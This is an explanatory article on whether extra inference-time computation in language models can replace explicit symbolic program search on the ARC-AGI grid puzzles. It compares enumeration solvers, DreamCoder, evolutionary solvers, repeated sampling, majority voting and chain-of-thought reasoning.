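# Can extra computation at inference time replace explicit symbolic search for novel reasoning?

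## The question and the puzzles used to test it

Test-time computation is the computation a system uses on a problem after receiving it, as opposed to the computation used to train the system. Early large language models used little of it. They answered each question with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text. Current models can use thousands of times more on one problem. Before answering, they write a chain of thought, which is text that later steps can read and build on, or they produce many answers and take the most common one. Some methods also update the weights on the examples that come with the problem.

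Explicit symbolic search is a much older way to use computation on a single problem. A computer generates candidate solutions in a formal language, tests each by exact rules and stops when one passes. The candidates can be short programs, proofs or plans of action. Given a suitable language and enough time, the search can find solutions that nobody has written down before. Researchers disagree about whether neural computation can do the same on novel tasks. A task is novel if the system has not seen its solution rule in training, even if the rule's basic ingredients are familiar.

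The best-known sceptic is François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles he judged to be beyond every machine-learning technique of the day, including deep learning. He also sketched a solver. Its designer would write a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with operations suited to the puzzles. The solver would search for programs in that language that turn the example inputs into the example outputs, prefer the simpler or more likely ones, and run them on the test input.

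The argument for symbolic search rests on what training does to a network. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the gradual refinement of a high-dimensional curve, from which the network later reads off approximate outputs. The curve is reliable near the training data. A puzzle with a new rule and three examples may lie far from that data, and an ordinary network no longer adjusts the curve when it meets the puzzle. A program, by contrast, either reproduces the examples exactly or fails, and a short one built from familiar operations can be correct on cases unlike anything in the training data. Few supporters of this approach want blind search, though. In *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers of a competition on the puzzles favoured a mixture in which a neural network suggests which programs to try.

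In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues briefly trained a language model on each puzzle's examples before it answered. The model solved 53% of a public set of puzzles that most successful systems had tackled by writing programs. They wrote that their results "challenge the assumption that symbolic components are strictly necessary", and suggested that the critical factor might be how much computation a system gets at test time, whether it uses that computation to manipulate symbols or adjust weights. The question is therefore whether success comes from the discrete, checkable form of a program or from the computation devoted to the individual problem.

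Both positions have since changed. When OpenAI's model o3 did well on the puzzles in December 2024, Chollet interpreted its long reasoning as a search over programs in natural language. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026 on a harder set of puzzles that the organisers released in March 2025. This result rules out the unqualified claim that neural systems cannot solve such puzzles. Chollet and colleagues make the narrower claim that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle problems one has no stored skill for, but that their reasoning remains "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage" in a way that human reasoning is not.

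### Intelligence as efficiency, and what counts as novel

Chollet defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The efficiency is relative to three quantities. Priors are what the system has built in before it starts. Experience is the data and practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the situations in the test lie from what the system has been through. Without its weights and averages, the formula comes down to a ratio for each task at which the system reaches a given level of skill:

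generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

A program that needed a hundred practice games to learn chess therefore ranks above an equally skilled one that needed ten million. Skill by itself counts for little because, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the benchmark, developers can "buy" it with unlimited priors or training data.

The denominator of Chollet's formula contains only priors and experience, although he mentioned efficiency in computation, time and energy as alternatives. The formula therefore does not penalise a system that spends a week on three examples. The organisers now treat the cost of each task as part of the result, so there are two measures of efficiency, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

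The definition also sets a demanding standard for "novel". Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on examples that they held back from training. These are new to the model, but its developer knew what kind of examples to expect and designed for them. Chollet's standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires the situation to be new to both the system and the people who built it. A chess position that no one has seen before is not novel to a chess engine in this sense, because the engine's programmers knew the rules of chess.

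This standard is hard to apply to a language model because it was trained on a large part of the public internet, and nobody can list every rule that occurs there. Novelty becomes a matter of degree and depends on the system as much as on the puzzle. Chollet also acknowledged that ARC came with no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle requires, and that no one had established that success on it predicts success at anything else.

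### Grids, hidden sets and human scores

The 2019 corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with harder tasks in the same format. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games instead. Each task in the first two versions is a puzzle about coloured grids. The solver sees a few example pairs, usually three, in which the same unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. It must then construct the full output grid for a test input. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten colours, which a language model typically receives as the digits 0 to 9. Every cell must be correct. The solver has two attempts at each test input; in 2019 it had three.

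People wrote every task by hand, and each follows a different rule. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of objects, simple topology and elementary arithmetic, which children acquire before about the age of four. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers lengthened the chains of steps, made more rules depend on context and tried to make brute-force enumeration useless, because it had worked on part of the first version. The newer puzzles are therefore harder both for this crude form of symbolic search and for neural networks.

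The puzzles test novel reasoning only if their answers stay out of the training data, so the organisers keep three kinds of test set. ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks, 400 for training and 400 for evaluation. The training tasks also demonstrate the Core Knowledge that the puzzles assume. Anyone can download all 800, so any model trained on web data may have seen them and their solutions. Another 100 tasks are semi-private. The organisers do not publish them but send them to commercial models through the companies' interfaces, with some risk of a leak. The last 100 are private and never leave machines that the organisers control. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

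This arrangement affects nearly every comparison between methods. Companies do not share the weights of their best models, so those models have only semi-private scores. The private scores come from competition entries, which run on limited hardware. The 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per task. A gap between a commercial model and a competition entry therefore reflects differences in method, budget and test set combined.

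The organisers often give human performance as 100%, but the average person scores lower. On the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, two people scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved everything. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one, so the 100% results from how they chose the tasks. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and found an average of 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. On ARC-AGI-2 the average person scores 60%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. A model that scores 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 is therefore level with a typical person but far behind a small group of people who pool their answers.

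### One puzzle, solved two ways

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, used a rule simple enough to follow by eye: recolour every non-zero cell green, then shift the figure one cell to the right. Black is 0 and green is 3. The leftmost column becomes black, and whatever crosses the right edge disappears. With small grids made up for illustration, the puzzle could look like this:

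```
            input        output

Example 1   0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
            1 1 0 0      0 3 3 0
            1 0 0 0      0 3 0 0
            0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0

Example 2   0 0 2        0 0 0
            0 2 0        0 0 3
            2 0 0        0 3 0

Test        4 0 0 0      ?
            4 4 0 0
            0 4 0 4
            0 0 0 0
```

A solver can go about it in two ways, and the names for them are induction and transduction. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, give the definitions that most later work follows. Induction means first finding a function f that maps the example inputs to the example outputs, and then computing f of the test input. In their experiments f is a Python program. For this puzzle one line is enough:

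```
def solve(grid):
    return [[0] + [3 if cell != 0 else 0 for cell in row[:-1]] for row in grid]
```

Each new row begins with a black cell (0), followed by all the old cells except the last, with every nonzero value changed to 3. The length of the rule depends on the language it is written in. In the lower-level DSL that Ouellette designed, recolouring alone takes four instructions: compare every cell with 0, use the results to choose black or the new colour for each cell, delete the intermediate list, and write the colours back into the grid.

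In transduction, the model receives the examples and the test input and outputs the answer grid cell by cell, without first writing a function. Here it outputs the sixteen digits 0300, 0330, 0030 and 0000. The network may have something like the rule inside it, but the method counts as transduction as long as the model never constructs an explicit rule.

The practical difference is that the solver can check the Python function by running it on both examples. If the function gets either one wrong, the solver discards it and tries another. There is no way to run a predicted grid on the examples. One could hide an example and see whether the model predicts its output, but the answer to the test input would still be a new prediction that could be wrong, whereas the program that passed the examples is the same one that produces the answer.

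However, a program can fit every example and still give the wrong answer on the test. The rule "turn blue and red cells green, leave other colours alone, then shift" fits both examples above, where the figures are blue (1) and red (2), but fails on the test, where the figure is yellow (4). Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples of a task gave a wrong answer. Preferring simple rules helps avoid such errors, and so does taking a vote among the programs that fit the examples.

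Li and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on the same problems with the same architecture. The models had similar overall scores but mostly solved different tasks, although the researchers had expected them to solve much the same ones. Induction did better on rules that required exact computation or combined several concepts, while transduction did better on vaguer, perceptual rules. The recolour-and-shift puzzle seems well suited to induction because it is a precise composition of two steps.

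The puzzle that combines recolouring to green with shifting to the right was novel for the networks in Ouellette's experiment. They had trained on each operation alone and on combinations of each with flips of the grid, but never on the two together. Ouellette thinks it conceivable that a language model that has read a great deal of code has already seen close relatives in training, such as moving the elements of a matrix or replacing some values with others. If so, the same grids could test recall in the language model rather than recombination.

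### What "replace" could mean

The question of whether test-time computation can replace symbolic search has three possible meanings, and the answer may differ for each.

They may be asking whether neural methods reach the same solutions as search. An equal average score does not settle that, because two systems can score alike and solve different puzzles, as the results of Li and colleagues show. The comparison has to be made on the particular tasks that search can solve. For the puzzle above, it matters only whether the sixteen digits are right.

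They may instead be asking about cost. Chollet and colleagues give the example of one ARC-AGI-1 task that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or piece of a word). Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same task. Token use can therefore differ more than a thousandfold between two neural systems, even before either is compared with a program search. It is also unclear which expenses to count. A search over a DSL is cheap to run once a person has spent months designing the language, and a language model is cheap to run once a company has paid for its training. In Chollet's terms, the DSL is a prior and the training data is experience, and a price per task leaves out both.

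Or they may want to know whether a system can solve the puzzles without a formal language or an exact checker. A language model that writes thousands of Python functions and runs each on the examples may solve them as well as a classical search does, but it still relies on symbols. It is a neuro-symbolic system, one in which a neural network and a rule-based component each do part of the reasoning, so its success is evidence for combining the two.

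Separating explicit symbolic search from other computation takes some care. Even the neural method of Akyürek and colleagues uses hand-written rules to rotate, reflect and recolour the examples, which gives the model more to train on, though those rules do not solve the puzzle. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) reports that parts of trained language models convert words into abstract variables, complete the pattern over those variables and then look up the value that belongs in the answer. Chollet and colleagues interpret a chain of thought as a program in natural language, and training on a puzzle's examples as the refinement of a program made of weights. If every successful computation counted as a search over programs, the question would be empty. A workable test for explicit symbolic search is whether exact rules outside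 the network determine what a valid candidate is or which candidates pass. Python and a proof checker supply such rules, but a chain of thought and variables that form inside the network during training do not.

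## Explicit search over programs

The simplest way to solve the recolour-and-shift puzzle by search is to try every short program in a suitable language. The designer first chooses the operations, and 18 are enough for this puzzle. Nine repaint every non-black cell in a single colour, one for each colour other than black. Four shift the grid one cell up, down, left or right and fill the gap with black. The rest are two mirror flips and three rotations. A program is a chain of these operations, each applied to the grid the previous one produced.

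The solver begins with the 18 programs of length one. It runs each on the examples and discards it at the first wrong cell. All of them fail, because the outputs differ from the inputs in both colour and position. The solver then moves on to the 18 × 18 = 324 programs of length two. One of these, "repaint green, then shift down", gets Example 2 right because the red diagonal looks the same after a shift down as after a shift right, but it fails on Example 1. Only two programs fit both examples: "repaint green, then shift right" and the same two operations in the other order. Both give the right answer on the test input. The solver has run at most 342 programs.

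The search was quick because the solution was short. With b operations there are b^d programs of length d, so 30 operations give 810,000 programs of length four and about 6.6 × 10^11 of length eight. At a million programs a second, the solver would test all the programs of length four in under a second but need more than a week for those of length eight. If each of the 30 operations also takes one of ten colours as an argument, the solver has 300 choices at every step and 8.1 billion programs of length four. With 30 operations, a computer a thousand times as fast can search only about two steps further in the same time.

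Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, distinguish three ways a program search can fail. The language may be unable to express the solution, the search may run out of time before reaching it, or the solver may accept a program that fits the examples but gets the test wrong. Fixing one failure tends to make another worse. For example, Python can express the solution to every ARC task, but a solver that enumerated Python programs would run out of time, and many of the programs it accepted would be useless because they only return the stored example outputs.

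### Cutting down the list

Giving the language types, such as grid, colour and number, can shorten the list of candidate programs. The solver then skips any program that gives an operation the wrong type, such as a grid where it expects a colour. The examples can also narrow the search early. ARGA, a solver by Xu and colleagues that Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe, derives constraints from the examples and temporarily sets aside operations that have recently done badly.

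Many of the remaining programs are duplicates. In the small language above, there are 81 ways to repaint a grid twice, but they have only nine different results, because the second repainting overwrites the first. At length three, 27 programs solve the example puzzle, and all of them repaint the figure green and shift it right, with one unnecessary repainting. A solver can detect such duplicates without analyzing the operations, by comparing the grids that two partial programs produce from the example inputs and the test input. If every grid matches, any further operation will have the same effect on both, so the solver keeps one program and drops the other. Programmers call this match observational equivalence. Dropping duplicates saves a great deal of work, but the number of distinct results still grows with every step.

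### Why short programs come first

Trying short programs first saves time, but it also assumes that shorter rules are more likely. The usual justification is the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. Picking one of 18 equally likely operations takes log2(18), or about 4.2 bits, so the two-step solution takes about 8.3 bits. If a program of n bits has a prior probability of 2^(−n), each extra operation makes a program 18 times less likely. The examples eliminate the programs that do not fit and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged, so the shortest program that fits is the most probable one. The same reasoning makes programs that merely store the answers unlikely, because storing the 16 cells of Example 1's output, at ten possible colours each, takes about 53 bits.

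The bet seems good for ARC, based on evidence from Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. They built a symbolic solver whose programs are lists of rules and checked how often a program that fitted all the examples also got the test right. The counts below cover the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with 120 seconds per task, and are summed over three runs. A program with no rules is a single operation on the whole grid, such as a rotation.

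| Rules in the program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks whose examples it fitted | 90 | 296 | 103 | 80 | 62 |
| Share of these it also solved | 100% | 95% | 77% | 64% | 47% |

This does not prove that length causes the errors. Harder tasks may need longer programs, and a larger set of programs contains more that fit the examples by chance. Sometimes the examples do not determine the rule. In one task, the solver found a program that draws rays from isolated pixels until they hit an object, and it reproduced all four example outputs. Unlike the examples, the test grid contained extra pixels in line with the rays, and the program joined them up wrongly. Favole and colleagues point out that the rule was consistent with all the available evidence.

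### Wind's solver

Enumeration dominated the early years of ARC. In 2020 Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, ran the first formal competition on the puzzles. The competition drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the interactive version of the benchmark. The winner, Johan Wind, solved about 20% of the private tasks without machine learning, and similar solvers led for the next three years.

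Wind hand-wrote 142 functions that each take a grid and return a changed one. As Bober-Irizar and Banerjee explain, the solver applies these functions to the input grids, then to the results, and stores every result in a graph. If a stored result matches the required output on all the examples, the search ends. Otherwise, a second routine stacks results on top of one another, choosing at each step the one that brings the picture closest to the example outputs. The solver can therefore build an answer from several chains of functions, such as a recoloured copy of a shape laid over the original grid.

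*Formal Fields* (2020), which describes a rival entry, reports that Wind's programs were four instructions long. There are about 400 million ways to chain four of the 142 functions, which helps explain why Wind spent time writing fast multi-core C++ code. Wind also spent time guessing which ideas the unseen puzzles might contain, to add them to the language. In Chollet's terms, those guesses are priors, and part of the 20% score is due to Wind.

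According to *ARC Prize 2024*, basic brute-force program search could technically have scored 49% as early as 2020, well over twice what Wind's solver managed. This suggests that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not prove that a system is doing anything more sophisticated.

### DreamCoder and learned guidance

Wind's solver carried nothing over from one puzzle to the next and tried its functions without estimating which ones suited the puzzle. DreamCoder, a system by Ellis and colleagues, improves on both points. It was not made for ARC, and its first applications included list processing and drawing with LOGO, a simple graphics language. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, who adapted it to ARC, describe it as cycling through three phases named after waking and sleeping.

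In the waking phase, DreamCoder enumerates programs for each task in order of description length and keeps those that reproduce the examples. On its own, this is the brute-force search described above.

In the next phase, "abstraction sleep", the system looks for parts that recur in the programs it has found. Two programs can share an idea without sharing any text, so it also considers versions of each program rewritten in up to three steps. It then adds the most useful shared parts to the language as new operations, measuring usefulness by how much they shorten the solutions found so far. On the LOGO tasks it acquired operations for drawing a polygon with any number of sides and a circle of any radius. A larger language means more choices at every step but fewer steps, which can greatly reduce the search. Suppose a solution is eight operations long in a language of 30, and the library then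 gains two operations that each do four of those steps. The solution is now two operations long in a language of 32, so there are 1,024 programs of that length to try instead of 6.6 × 10^11.

The third phase, "dreaming sleep", trains a neural network to guide the search. The network takes a task's examples as input and estimates how likely each operation is to appear at each place in the solution. Those estimates replace the general-purpose probabilities, so promising programs get shorter descriptions and the search reaches them sooner. Solved tasks are far too few to train a network on, so DreamCoder generates its own by drawing random programs from its language, running each on some input grids and using the result as a task with a known answer.

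When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee applied this to ARC, the random programs were so complicated that even a person could not have solved the resulting tasks, and the network learned nothing useful from them. After they limited the programs to a depth of three operations, the network shortened the descriptions of solutions by about 30% and cut the number of programs tried before finding a solution by a factor of about ten. Their version solved three times as many tasks as the previous attempt to use DreamCoder on ARC, although that attempt had tackled only 36 tasks, with five basic operations and no network to guide the search.

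A factor of ten is modest when each extra operation multiplies the work by 30. A 30% cut in program length would help far more on long programs, since taking 12 bits off a 40-bit program leaves about 4,000 times fewer candidates. But a network trained on programs of depth three may not be able to guide a search for programs of depth eight. The library has a similar limit, because DreamCoder builds it only from tasks that the search has already solved. If the waking phase solves nothing in some family of puzzles, DreamCoder has nothing from which to learn the operations that family needs.

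DreamCoder is a neuro-symbolic system in which a neural network guides the search for programs and a symbolic check tests each program against the examples. A poor network slows the search and can change which of several fitting programs the solver finds first, but it cannot make a program that fails an example pass the check. Ouellette's GridCoder 2 also uses a network to guide a search over a domain-specific language.

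### Two solvers without neural networks

Search with no neural component made a modest comeback in 2026. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents one such solver, AlexNot, which looks for the program that best compresses the examples, weighing the program's complexity against its number of errors. A short program that gets a few cells wrong therefore earns partial credit, which it would not get under a pass-or-fail test.

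AlexNot uses that credit to run an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones and repeats. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge guide the search, much as the network does in DreamCoder. The search produces a set of weighted answers rather than a single best program, and a person can read every step of the reasoning.

On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, AlexNot scored 13.33%, or 16 of the 120 tasks. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the three best private scores of the 2025 competition, which were 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% according to Vahdati and colleagues, and calculate that AlexNot is over 5,000 times cheaper. The cost comparison is hard to dispute, but the score comparison is weaker because anyone who writes heuristics can study the public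 tasks, while the 2025 entrants faced tasks they had never seen.

AlexNot was also run on hidden tasks. On Kaggle's hardware it finished all 240 semi-private and private tasks in under five minutes, leaving nearly all of the twelve-hour limit for another system. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 and that adjusts its weights on each task, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03%, but on the private tasks rather than the leaderboard's semi-private ones, so the difference is only a rough guide to AlexNot's contribution. AlexNot can raise the joint score only by solving tasks that NVARC gets wrong, so a gain would fit Li and colleagues' finding that induction and transduction solve different puzzles.

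By December 2026 this was far below the top scores. On the same leaderboard, a system of coding agents by Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22. Those agents also build and test programs, but they use a large language model to write them. Case and Danger present AlexNot to show that symbolic reasoning can do some of the work very cheaply, and do not propose a return to purely symbolic AI.

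FairlySymbolic, the solver that Favole and colleagues published in November 2026, also uses evolutionary search and has no neural component. Each candidate has three parts that evolve together. A parser turns the grid into a graph of objects and the relations between them, a program of at most five rules changes the graph, and a projector paints the result back onto a grid. Each rule selects objects, such as the largest one or all those touching a red one, and applies one of 55 types of action to them.

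The solver needs to know which of two wrong answers is closer to the right one. For this it computes a distance

d = d_o + 0.3 d_p

where d_p measures the share of wrong cells and d_o compares the objects in the two grids by number, overlap, colour, shape and position. The object term makes a real difference. With 120 seconds per task, the solver got 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks right with the full measure, 153 when it counted only perfectly reproduced examples, and 107 when it drew candidates at random.

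Once a program fits, the solver uses its remaining time to look for a shorter one. It also penalises rules that depend on a colour found in only one example. In the recolour-and-shift puzzle, this penalty would apply to the over-narrow rule "turn blue and red cells green", because blue appears only in Example 1 and red only in Example 2. Removing blue from the rule would make the program fail Example 1, so the solver prefers a rule that covers every non-black cell.

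With 3,840 seconds per task, FairlySymbolic solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which Favole and colleagues consider comparable to Wind's solver. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 3 of 120 (2.5%), and its official entry also scored 2.5% on the semi-private set. Raising the limit from 840 to 3,840 seconds increased the number of ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks whose examples it could fit from 7 to 10, but it still solved only 3. AlexNot solved about five times as many of the same tasks in a small fraction of the time. The two systems differ in too many ways to say why, but the reason is clearly not the amount of computation.

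### Concepts that the language lacks

A search cannot find a rule that its language cannot express. FairlySymbolic failed a task in which a grey area works as a colour legend, with markers arranged to show how to colour the objects elsewhere in the grid. It found a sequence of selections and recolourings that fitted both examples, but it missed the connection with the legend, for which its language has no direct operation.

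Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) did not expect adding operations, even many of them, to bring such methods anywhere near human performance, because ARC is so open-ended. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, they tested the two best programs from the 2020 contest on their own puzzles, which they sorted by concept, such as counting or completing a shape. The runner-up used 50 hand-made operations and a genetic algorithm.

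Favole and colleagues have since tried this. They ran FairlySymbolic on ConceptARC, noted which concepts it could not handle and extended the language until its score rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. That score shows little, since they made the extensions for these puzzles, but the extensions also raised the number of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks solved from 73 to 110, and they had not targeted those tasks. On the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, the number solved stayed at 3. So added concepts carry over to new puzzles, at least when the puzzles need one or two of them at a time. Favole and colleagues suggest that ARC-AGI-2 may need a library that grows as the solver works, as DreamCoder's does.

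In 55 runs with different settings, an earlier version of FairlySymbolic never solved 192 of the 400 training tasks. Some of these failures may be due to the search rather than the language, with solutions that were expressible but too deep to find. Favole and colleagues warn that nobody can tell without checking each task.

A library makes useful combinations easier to find, but the original language could already express all of them. Starting from a general language such as Python removes that restriction but makes the list of candidate programs too long to search, unless something can pick out the few worth running. Using language models to write Python is one way to do this.

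### From grids to objects

People see objects in a grid, but a program receives an array of numbers. A rule such as "move the largest object" therefore needs a definition of which cells belong together. In Example 2 of the recolour-and-shift puzzle, the three red cells touch only at their corners, so they form one object if diagonal contact counts and three if it doesn't. The choice does not affect a rule that shifts the whole grid, but it would affect any rule that counts, sorts or moves objects, and no single convention suits every task.

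*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) cites this as a reason to prefer neural networks. It describes ARC puzzles as more "perceptual" and qualitative than quantitative, and notes that even a few basic priors allow a nearly infinite number of transformations, too many for any search to cover. Li and colleagues' finding that direct prediction does better on vague, perceptual rules is consistent with this view.

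Supporters of symbolic search have replied by making the choice of objects part of the search. ARGA converts each grid into a graph of objects and looks for rules on the graph. FairlySymbolic goes further by evolving the conversion along with the program. Its parser has 44 adjustable settings, including whether cells that touch diagonally count as connected, what colour the background is and whether to treat enclosed holes as objects. In one task, coloured dots have to slide towards a grey bar and turn grey when they reach it. The evolved parser made the bar the largest object and each dot a separate object, and two rules were then enough to solve the task.

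The approach has improved results. On a set of 160 ARC-AGI-1 tasks that mostly involve objects, FairlySymbolic solved 87 at the first attempt, while ARGA had solved 57 and GPAR, a solver by Lei and colleagues that treats the puzzles as planning problems, had solved 79. But the parser can only divide a grid in ways its designers thought of. When a puzzle needs a different division, the solver again lacks a necessary concept, this time for dividing the grid, and a longer search over rules will not supply it.

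## Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

A language model needs no hand-written list of operations, because its training data includes colour legends, rays, enclosed holes and many other ideas that the designers of a symbolic solver have to add one by one. But the model draws each token from a probability distribution, so it can solve a puzzle on one run and fail on the next. The simplest way to use more computation on a puzzle is therefore sampling, which means running the model many times and collecting the different answers.

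### What repeated attempts can reach

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that gets each task right on 2% of its attempts would score about 2% on a test that allows one attempt per task. With 100 independent attempts per task, it would produce at least one correct answer on about 87% of tasks, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13.

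The same 2% average can come from a different kind of model. Suppose p is 0.04 on half of the tasks and 0 on the other half. With 100 attempts per task, the model solves 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall. Even a million attempts would not raise this above 50%, because repeated sampling helps only on tasks where the model sometimes finds the idea. A test with one attempt per task cannot distinguish the two models.

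A language model gives every possible string some probability, so p is never exactly zero, but a probability of 10^(−12) is effectively zero. Sampling keeps drawing the most probable programs, whereas enumeration never tests the same program twice and, given enough time, reaches every program that its language can express, however unlikely.

Most real sets of tasks lie between these two cases. N attempts will usually solve a task if p is well above 1/N and usually fail if p is well below it. Suppose a sixth of the tasks have p between 0.1 and 1, another sixth between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on down to one in a million. Accuracy then rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of N, gaining about 17 percentage points each time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

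ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes this pattern in two cases. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, showed it on a mathematics competition. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also found it when he had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI-1 task and ran them on the examples. His method scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-4o answering once. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per task.

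The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of models. On a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma 2B model solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% when given 10,000 attempts at each. Models in the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of such curves. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate over a benchmark shrinks much more slowly, because problems with tiny values of p soon make up nearly all the remaining failures.

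In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, also from 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation on each problem. Their model could produce parallel answers or revise one answer repeatedly, and the better choice depended on the problem's difficulty. Matching the method to the difficulty gave the same accuracy on competition mathematics with up to four times less computation. On problems the model could already sometimes solve, extra test-time computation let it outperform a model with about 14 times as many parameters. On the hardest problems no method made much progress, as the formula predicts when p is close to zero.

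### Finding an answer and recognising it

The formula counts a task as solved if any of the samples is correct, but the system still has to select the correct one. A proof checker can do this for proofs, and running programs on the examples rules out most incorrect ones, but there is no such check for a predicted ARC grid.

One way around this is majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common. It works because a grid has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, so wrong answers tend to differ while right answers match. If a model is right on 10% of its attempts and its errors all differ, the correct grid will nearly always be the most common among 100 samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for language models. Voting raised the score of Google's PaLM on school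 mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting also fails when many attempts make the same error. In the recolour-and-shift puzzle, suppose a model infers the correct rule, that every coloured cell turns green, on 40% of its attempts. On another 45% it infers that only blue and red cells turn green, so it leaves the yellow figure in the test yellow. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 attempts returns the yellow figure about 96% of the time, because more votes make the model's most frequent answer more likely to win. ARC allows two attempts per test input, so the solver could submit both grids and still succeed.

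The alternative is a learned judge, a second model (or the same one with a different prompt) that scores each answer. Even a low error rate matters when right answers are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones. If p is 0.02, then 100 samples contain on average two right answers, of which the judge accepts 1.8, and 98 wrong ones, of which it accepts 4.9. An accepted answer is right about 27% of the time, however many samples are drawn. A judge that ranks answers can do worse with more samples. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found that accuracy began to fall beyond about 400 solutions per problem. They suspected that the larger sets included wrong solutions that the judge mistakenly scored highly.

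Brown and colleagues found that 10,000 samples from Meta's Llama 3 models contained a right answer to more than 95% of mathematics problems, but majority voting and learned judges stopped improving after a few hundred samples. Exact checking therefore helps most when a system's correct answers are rare, since a majority vote is usually enough for a model that is right half the time.

### A chain of thought as computation

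Sampling repeats the same computation, whereas a chain of thought lengthens a single attempt. There is a mathematical reason to expect the extra length to matter.

Almost all language models are transformers, networks whose number of layers, called the depth, stays fixed even when the problem gets harder. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can compute only what a TC0 circuit can, assuming the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC0 circuits have a fixed number of layers, a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length, and gates that can check whether enough of their inputs are on.

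Such circuits probably cannot solve some simple problems. Suppose five different cups in a row are rearranged n times, the input lists every rearrangement, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. This is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC1, where the depth of the circuit may grow with the logarithm of n. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem in one pass for every n. A chain of thought makes it easy, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement and use it to work out the next. Each step takes the same small amount of work, and the number of steps can grow with n.

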